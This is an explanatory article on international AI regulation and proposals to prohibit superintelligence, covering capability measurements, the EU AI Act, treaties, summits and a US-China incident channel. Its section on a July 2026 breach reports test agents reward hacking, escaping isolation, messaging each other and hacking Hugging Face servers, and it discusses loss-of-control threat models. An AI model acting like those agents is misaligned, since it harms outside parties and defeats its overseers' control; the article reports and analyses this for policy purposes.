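# International regulation of advanced AI and the safety research required before superintelligence

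## What superintelligence is and why its safety might need international rules

International regulation of advanced AI is the attempt by states to agree on common rules for which of the most capable AI systems companies may build, what companies must show before building them, and who checks. The subject is young. It arose because several large AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence, a machine that would outperform people at all intellectual work, and because researchers and some of the companies' own executives fear that nobody yet knows how to control such a machine. Proposals range from a worldwide ban to leaving the matter to national law, and all of them depend on unfinished safety research.

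### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. The models that qualify change quickly. GPT-4 led the field in early 2023 but would not count today.

Each of these models consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a halt to the development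 of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time, as algorithms and data improve.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but a superintelligence would also have to surpass people at contract law, drug design, military planning and AI research. Scher and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across all cognitive domains, to arrive first. The ability to do AI research matters most for timing, because AGI with that ability might then produce much stronger successors within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

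Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. The word also refers to research toward that goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a harmless failure from about a decade ago in a boat-racing video game. The program earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training produced the behaviour, and people mostly cannot read the program's weights, so an engineer cannot find a faulty line and delete it.

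Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, if a system had copied itself onto machines that its developer does not run, the developer could not stop it by switching off its own computers. Losing control of a weak system would be a nuisance, but Scher and colleagues argue that losing control of a misaligned ASI would plausibly result in human extinction, either because the system eliminated people who might build a rival to it or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not include human survival.

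### The pace of progress in 2026

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

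*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates on 20 November using far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result from the news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly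 every 3.6 months.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A horizon of one week refers to how long the work would take a person. A model usually works several times faster, so it would not run unattended for a week. Its success may also be unreliable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced member of the team would often need less. The tasks are also tidy, with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can mark.

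AI models do worse on tasks that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

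Figures from inside the companies also show fast but uneven improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of November 2026, reports that its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up, an estimate that is also very uncertain, to the use of AI in the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check these findings. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment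 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into its systems. (An agent is a model that has tools, such as a browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.)

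OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to cut the test computers off from the internet. Most of the problems came from a research model that it did not intend to release. Agents that should have worked alone found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part the next day. One of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled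 a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and traced it largely to reward hacking, the same fault as in the boat race but in much more capable software. Agents stuck on test questions that may have had no solution kept trying riskier routes, without improving their scores. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour separately from OpenAI and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some details. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

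This was a limited loss of control, since the agents were trying to get a test result and people stopped them once they were noticed. It is indirect evidence about superintelligence but stronger evidence about developers, because one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world did not know for more than a week what its own systems were doing, and another company suffered part of the damage.

### Why national rules might not be enough

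A government can license, inspect and fine developers on its own territory, but not a laboratory abroad whose system does harm at home. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that a few places build the models while the risks can travel anywhere. He was speaking before the AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* also reports his figures on countries' capacity to respond: high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. At the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of systems that behave in ways their developers did not always foresee and called for talks on a common framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global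 AI Safety Framework*.

Companies can also move AI development between countries. If one country requires expensive tests and its neighbour does not, a company has a reason to train its models next door, and both governments have a reason to keep their rules lenient. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres warned of such a race to the bottom on safety standards. The strength of this effect is hard to estimate. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which limits where a company could go, and a government with a large market can impose conditions on anyone who wants to sell there. In his message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on agreement to a set of security principles.

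Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce a pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If these estimates are right, a national pause would add little safety and give up the lead, so even a government convinced of the danger may be unwilling to pause (a later section covers these incentives to race). The estimates come from supporters of a global halt, and they cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier; nobody knows how much further ASI lies beyond it.

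All three arguments would apply to many technologies, most of which states regulate well enough by trial and error. The case for treating ASI differently rests on the claim that the first serious error might leave no chance to recover. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. In February 2026, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs work on global AI risks at the Canadian think tank CIGI, said in Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that the whole world might have an interest in waiting until someone can show that superintelligence is controllable.

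### The view that national law and company practice suffice

The United States government is the most powerful opponent of international restraint on AI. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would not stifle the technology, and he likened people who worry about AI to people who warn about climate change, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an Indian Express opinion article that argues against the speech. India's government is also wary of heavy regulation, and its minister Jitin Prasada described a policy of avoiding over-regulation so that innovation can thrive. A milder preference for voluntary action has wide support, though a country could share it and still want binding rules later. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which refers to "industry-led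 voluntary measures", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026).

There is a serious argument for this position. Companies see problems first and can act within days. After the July breach, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed training runs and tightened its isolation of agents under test, all without a treaty. Liability law also gives companies a reason to prevent damage they would have to pay for. Ordinary courts know how to handle a case like the breach, which has an identifiable firm on each side and a loss that can be priced. International bodies are slower. The UN first convened a group of experts on information security in 2004, and the article in The Indian Express concedes that the resulting norms of state behaviour are still voluntary. The article, by a defence and technology policy adviser,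 concludes that AI needs a few binding rules from the start. A sceptic could conclude from the same history that an attempt at binding rules would fare no better.

Some observers also argue that established AI firms call for regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. That may be true of some executives, but their motives are little evidence of whether the rules would work. Liability has a more basic gap, because it works only after harm has occurred, and only if a court can reach the defendant and the defendant can pay. Developers therefore have much less incentive to prevent losses that would bankrupt them or that occur in countries whose courts cannot reach them, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim.

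### The view that the danger is remote or overstated

Other critics doubt that superintelligence is near enough to organise policy around. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, responded to METR's chart in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview had just reached 16 hours on it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he wrote that succeeding half the time on software tasks is a low bar, and that he saw no evidence that the model was an important step towards broad superintelligence. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further, arguing that the benchmark is almost useless for judging such scenarios because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR's harder tasks of November address part of Marcus's complaint, but they support his doubt about work that cannot be marked automatically.

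The critique with the most data behind it is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026 by the writer Ramez Naam, who used records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in the models' favour, and that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times too high, respectively. A 33-fold gap would not by itself put superintelligence far off, because it is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. The delay would be longer if ability at real work doubles much more slowly than that, and Naam finds that at OpenAI it grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. However, his finding covers only five months at one company, and OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks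 doubled over a slightly longer period.

If Naam is right, governments have more time than the forecasts suggest. That weakens the case for an emergency halt more than the case for rules about present systems, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. Scher and colleagues would still start early, because the hardware may spread more widely and become harder to monitor the longer states wait. They also accept that an unnecessary halt would prevent useful AI from being built and cause losses for industry and financial markets.

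## The international rules and forums that exist today

States already have some rules and forums for the AI that companies build today. As of late November 2026, the European Union's AI Act is the only one of these that places enforceable duties on frontier developers from outside the EU. Most signatories to a human rights treaty on AI have not yet ratified it. The rest are scientific bodies that advise governments and declarations that are not legally binding.

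### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as a regulation, a kind of law that applies directly in all its member states. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document how it built and tested the model, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

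Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds a threshold, which a later section covers. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to break its safeguards), reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, and protect it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The Act's preamble lists risks that developers should consider, including help with biological weapons, problems of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. European legislators therefore considered loss of control, but the binding articles contain no specific test for it.

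Because these duties are so broad, the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. A developer may show that it complies with the Act by following the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face breach, such a deadline would have started only once OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own.

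The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based or train their models. A Californian or Chinese developer with customers in the EU therefore has the same obligations as the French company Mistral, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though an order to withdraw a model could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

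For superintelligence, the Act's main weakness is that it regulates what companies put on the market. It excludes military and national security uses, and it largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale. A developer that sells a model in the EU must manage risks that arise during that model's development, but a company that kept its strongest system for its own research could fall outside the Act altogether. The unreleased research model behind most of the July breach is a borderline case. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator might argue that agents that reached the open internet came under the Act, but OpenAI could reply that it had meant the test to stay isolated. The EU also cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model in another country if the company never offers it to Europeans.

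### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. In a notice on Albania's signature in June, the Council of Europe (2026) describes the AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

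The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed the EU's ratification as the only one among 21 signatories. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. No EU country is listed separately, so the most likely candidates are signatories such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four states ratified in December 2026, it would not enter into force until April 2027.

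Signing the convention has a small legal effect even before ratification, because the general law of treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", because governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before its institutions have begun work. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which relays his analysis, suggests that some of the delay in ratifying comes from routine steps such as parliamentary votes and legal reviews. Governments may also hesitate because ratification would start a Conference of the Parties, in which states would interpret the text and monitor how members carry it out.

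Once in force, the convention will oblige parties to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, to give people a remedy when a system harms their rights, and to assess and reduce risks. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium. These duties apply fully to public authorities. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other suitable measures. According to declarations reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so by enforcing its AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

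A party that broke its obligations would face little more than criticism from the others. The Conference of the Parties is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as Portfolio points out. The convention also does not cover national defence, and it exempts activities that protect national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. These exemptions resemble those of the AI Act and would easily cover a secret government project to build ASI. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Joe Biden, but China has not.

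### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence once a year and can issue shorter briefs on particular subjects, but they do not recommend policies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of Panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

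The Panel issued a brief on loss of human control in September 2026. Another of its papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages, according to Berliner Zeitung. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, for example. A safety test in English may therefore show little about how a model behaves for most of the world's users.

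Governments are not obliged to do more than consider the Panel's findings. The same is true of the UN's climate panel, yet states have negotiated treaties based on its reports. However, AI changes much faster than the climate. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles more than three times between annual reports. Short briefs can partly make up for the wait between reports.

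The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and researchers with no mandate to adopt rules. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion about AI. Earlier forums therefore included few governments, and many of the states that would have to join a worldwide agreement are new to the subject.

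### The network of AI security institutes and its joint tests

An AI security institute, called an AI safety institute in some countries, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission founded a network of these institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The network can't order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and most members need the developer's consent to get access to a model before release.

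The network runs joint tests, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way. In the first, in November 2024, experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made up answers that a supplied text did not support. The institutes found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the results. Under a treaty that relies on test scores, a developer and an inspector could therefore honestly disagree about whether a model had crossed a limit.

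Singapore's institute led a second exercise in early 2025 with participants from nine countries and the EU. They tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts tried to draw out harmful answers in five areas: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge, compared with the human reviewers, varied by language and kind of harm. Automated judging makes large tests affordable, but institutes that rely on it across languages would need people to check a share of the results.

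A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyberattacks. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on how to run such tests properly than on which model scored best. None of the three exercises was designed to measure loss of control, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those the institutes tested. The exercises are evidence that governments can cooperate on measurement, but they provide much less evidence about whether the institutes could judge a system close to superintelligence.

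### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The political forums began in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments and AI companies to a meeting at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The participants also agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

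At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This remains one of the most demanding commitments that frontier developers have made together. However, each company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance, and the agreement has no penalty for a company that changes its mind.

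The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, devoted less of its agenda to safety. According to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, 61 countries signed its declaration, including China, India, Germany and France, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against rules that would hold back the technology. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced the declaration on voluntary measures, which 88 countries and organisations endorsed. Support for the summit texts broadened from Bletchley to New Delhi, but the later texts committed frontier developers to less than the Seoul promises had.

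### The calls of September and November 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, smaller groups of states began to issue sharper texts. Norway and Finland led the first, published on 21 September 2026 as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its opening paragraphs refer to recent cases in which AI systems circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. The signatories make three demands:

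1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

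The third demand is the most ambitious, since it brings verification and capability thresholds into a text that heads of government signed. But it is worded as a demand to "explore", and the Call sets no date. Mandatory testing would also require laws, which the signatories do not commit to passing themselves.

The first published list includes leaders of 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan were not on the list. Head Topics, citing Gill, reports that 32 states had signed by the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November. Singapore has also proposed its own convention, described in a later section.

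On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into a similar text, the Paris Call for AI Security. It came out of a meeting, held partly by video, of leaders from eight countries, the US Treasury Secretary, researchers and executives of seven companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Six states signed initially. Two weeks later, in a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX.

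ABC Color reports the commitments from the French presidency's statement. Developers promise to disclose the known abilities, limits and risks of their advanced models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of reprisal, and undertake to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The signatories will work together on a common evaluation method covering cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public database and study a mechanism for international cooperation on incidents.

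A working database of test results would be useful even without a treaty, because governments that cannot test models themselves could consult it. Clear liability across borders would address a gap described in the previous section. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French statement sets no timetable and no sanctions for signatories that do nothing. The signatories also differ on how closely to coordinate. Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, while the British government plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

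### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Most of the world's frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an arrangement covering only these two countries could still achieve a great deal. Their governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, relaying Chinese radio, reports that they discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

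Trump and Xi took up the subject again when they met in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) summarises the two AI commitments in the fact sheet that the White House published on 25 September. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communication about serious incidents. The dialogue's official title is the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the dialogue deals only with ASI. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a message or what each side would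 have to disclose.

Experts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what the channel would need to work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. He thought an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

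The July breach shows why Triolo's first condition matters. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, several days after the intrusion. In the meantime, Chinese officials might have taken it for a deliberate American attack. A hotline can clear up such a misunderstanding only if the government using it knows what its companies' systems are doing.

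The exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press accounts do not report a separate session of the Dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Neither side has announced a result on this.

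The two governments also describe the outcome differently. Although he had argued that regulation would help China win, Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. On the same day, Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account mentions more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under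 human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

All these versions include human control except Trump's, which was too vague to tell. Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 nuclear understanding because it also covers conventional operations, but the word "major" could exempt smaller ones. He also did not explain what a human would have to do. Neither government has published any limit on how capable a model companies may train. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, had argued before the Shenzhen meeting that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic first step was for each country to explain how it sees the risks.

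### The Bridgetown summit

The Bridgetown summit of 23 November included small states that rarely have a say in AI rules, and it was never meant to produce a treaty or binding regulation. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres, in his opening address, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". At the close, he and the hosts more cautiously asked states to "begin discussions", so the one-year deadline is Guterres's own request and binds no government.

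The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to do this work. Countries would also report serious incidents across borders. Guterres wants compatible national systems instead of one set of rules for everyone. WAM reports that he asked for common terms and comparable assessments. Gill described the framework as a structure on which countries can build their own safety systems, and said it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

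Barbados's Prime Minister Mia Mottley went further, agreeing when asked that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and argued that sellers should have to accept this as a condition of purchase. The EU already uses access to its market to impose terms on companies. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little chance of doing so alone because a developer could leave, but a group of small states making the same demand would have more bargaining power.

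Funding and leadership are both uncertain. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI expertise, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung, which also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and he said he would urge his successor to give particular attention to keeping AI under control, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports. Military AI was not on the agenda, and separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had produced only an agreement to keep talking until 2028.

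### The instruments compared

The table is current to the end of November 2026, except for the number of ratifications of the Council of Europe's convention, which is from 23 October.

| Instrument | Parties | Force | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states; applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal of models | Military use; most research before release; models kept for internal use |
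| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Binding once in force; no sanctions | Four ratifications missing; defence, national security and most research exempt |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; the US voted against the Panel's membership | Advice and discussion | No power to make rules; military AI excluded |
| Network of AI security institutes | Ten founding members, including the US and the European Commission | Technical cooperation | China outside; access to models mostly voluntary |
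| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | From 28 countries and the EU (Bletchley) to 88 countries and organisations (New Delhi) | Political | Companies judge their own compliance with the Seoul promises |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 32 states and the European Commission | Political | No date or enforcement; new institution only to be explored |
| US–China dialogue and channel | United States and China | Political | No published threshold for incidents or start date; no limits on development |
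| Paris Call | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Political | No timetable or sanctions |
| Bridgetown call | Issued by the UN and Barbados | Request to UN members | No text yet; no pledged funds; no commitment from the US or China |

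## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

No rule in force at the end of November 2026 limits how capable a model a company may build. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want such a limit. They agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, but they differ on which countries should lead a ban and what would end it.

### The statement of October 2025

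On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and strong public support for developing it. The statement had collected 134,015 signatures by the following June. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names early signatories who agree on little else, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

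The statement leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles a licensing system, in which a developer may proceed after proving to a regulator that its system is safe. The statement's wording is stricter, because it requires both broad scientific agreement and the public's consent.

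One signatory defends the second condition in the essay *The perpetual technological cage*, arguing that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence, but without a global consensus not everyone would share the benefits. People might therefore reasonably refuse even a safe system.

In a poll of American adults released with the statement, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% favoured unregulated development. In a second poll, of 1,004 likely voters, released with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% favoured a prohibition for now. Both polls come from campaigners for restrictions and cover only the United States. If the 30% hold to their answer, public support for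 developing superintelligence could also be lacking long after scientists agree that it is safe.

The institute has since made more immediate demands. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar companies that don't comply from its market. He also calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. Governments could pass most of these measures as national law without waiting for a treaty.

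### The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A month after the statement, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition might look like. They took many of its provisions from arms control agreements, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

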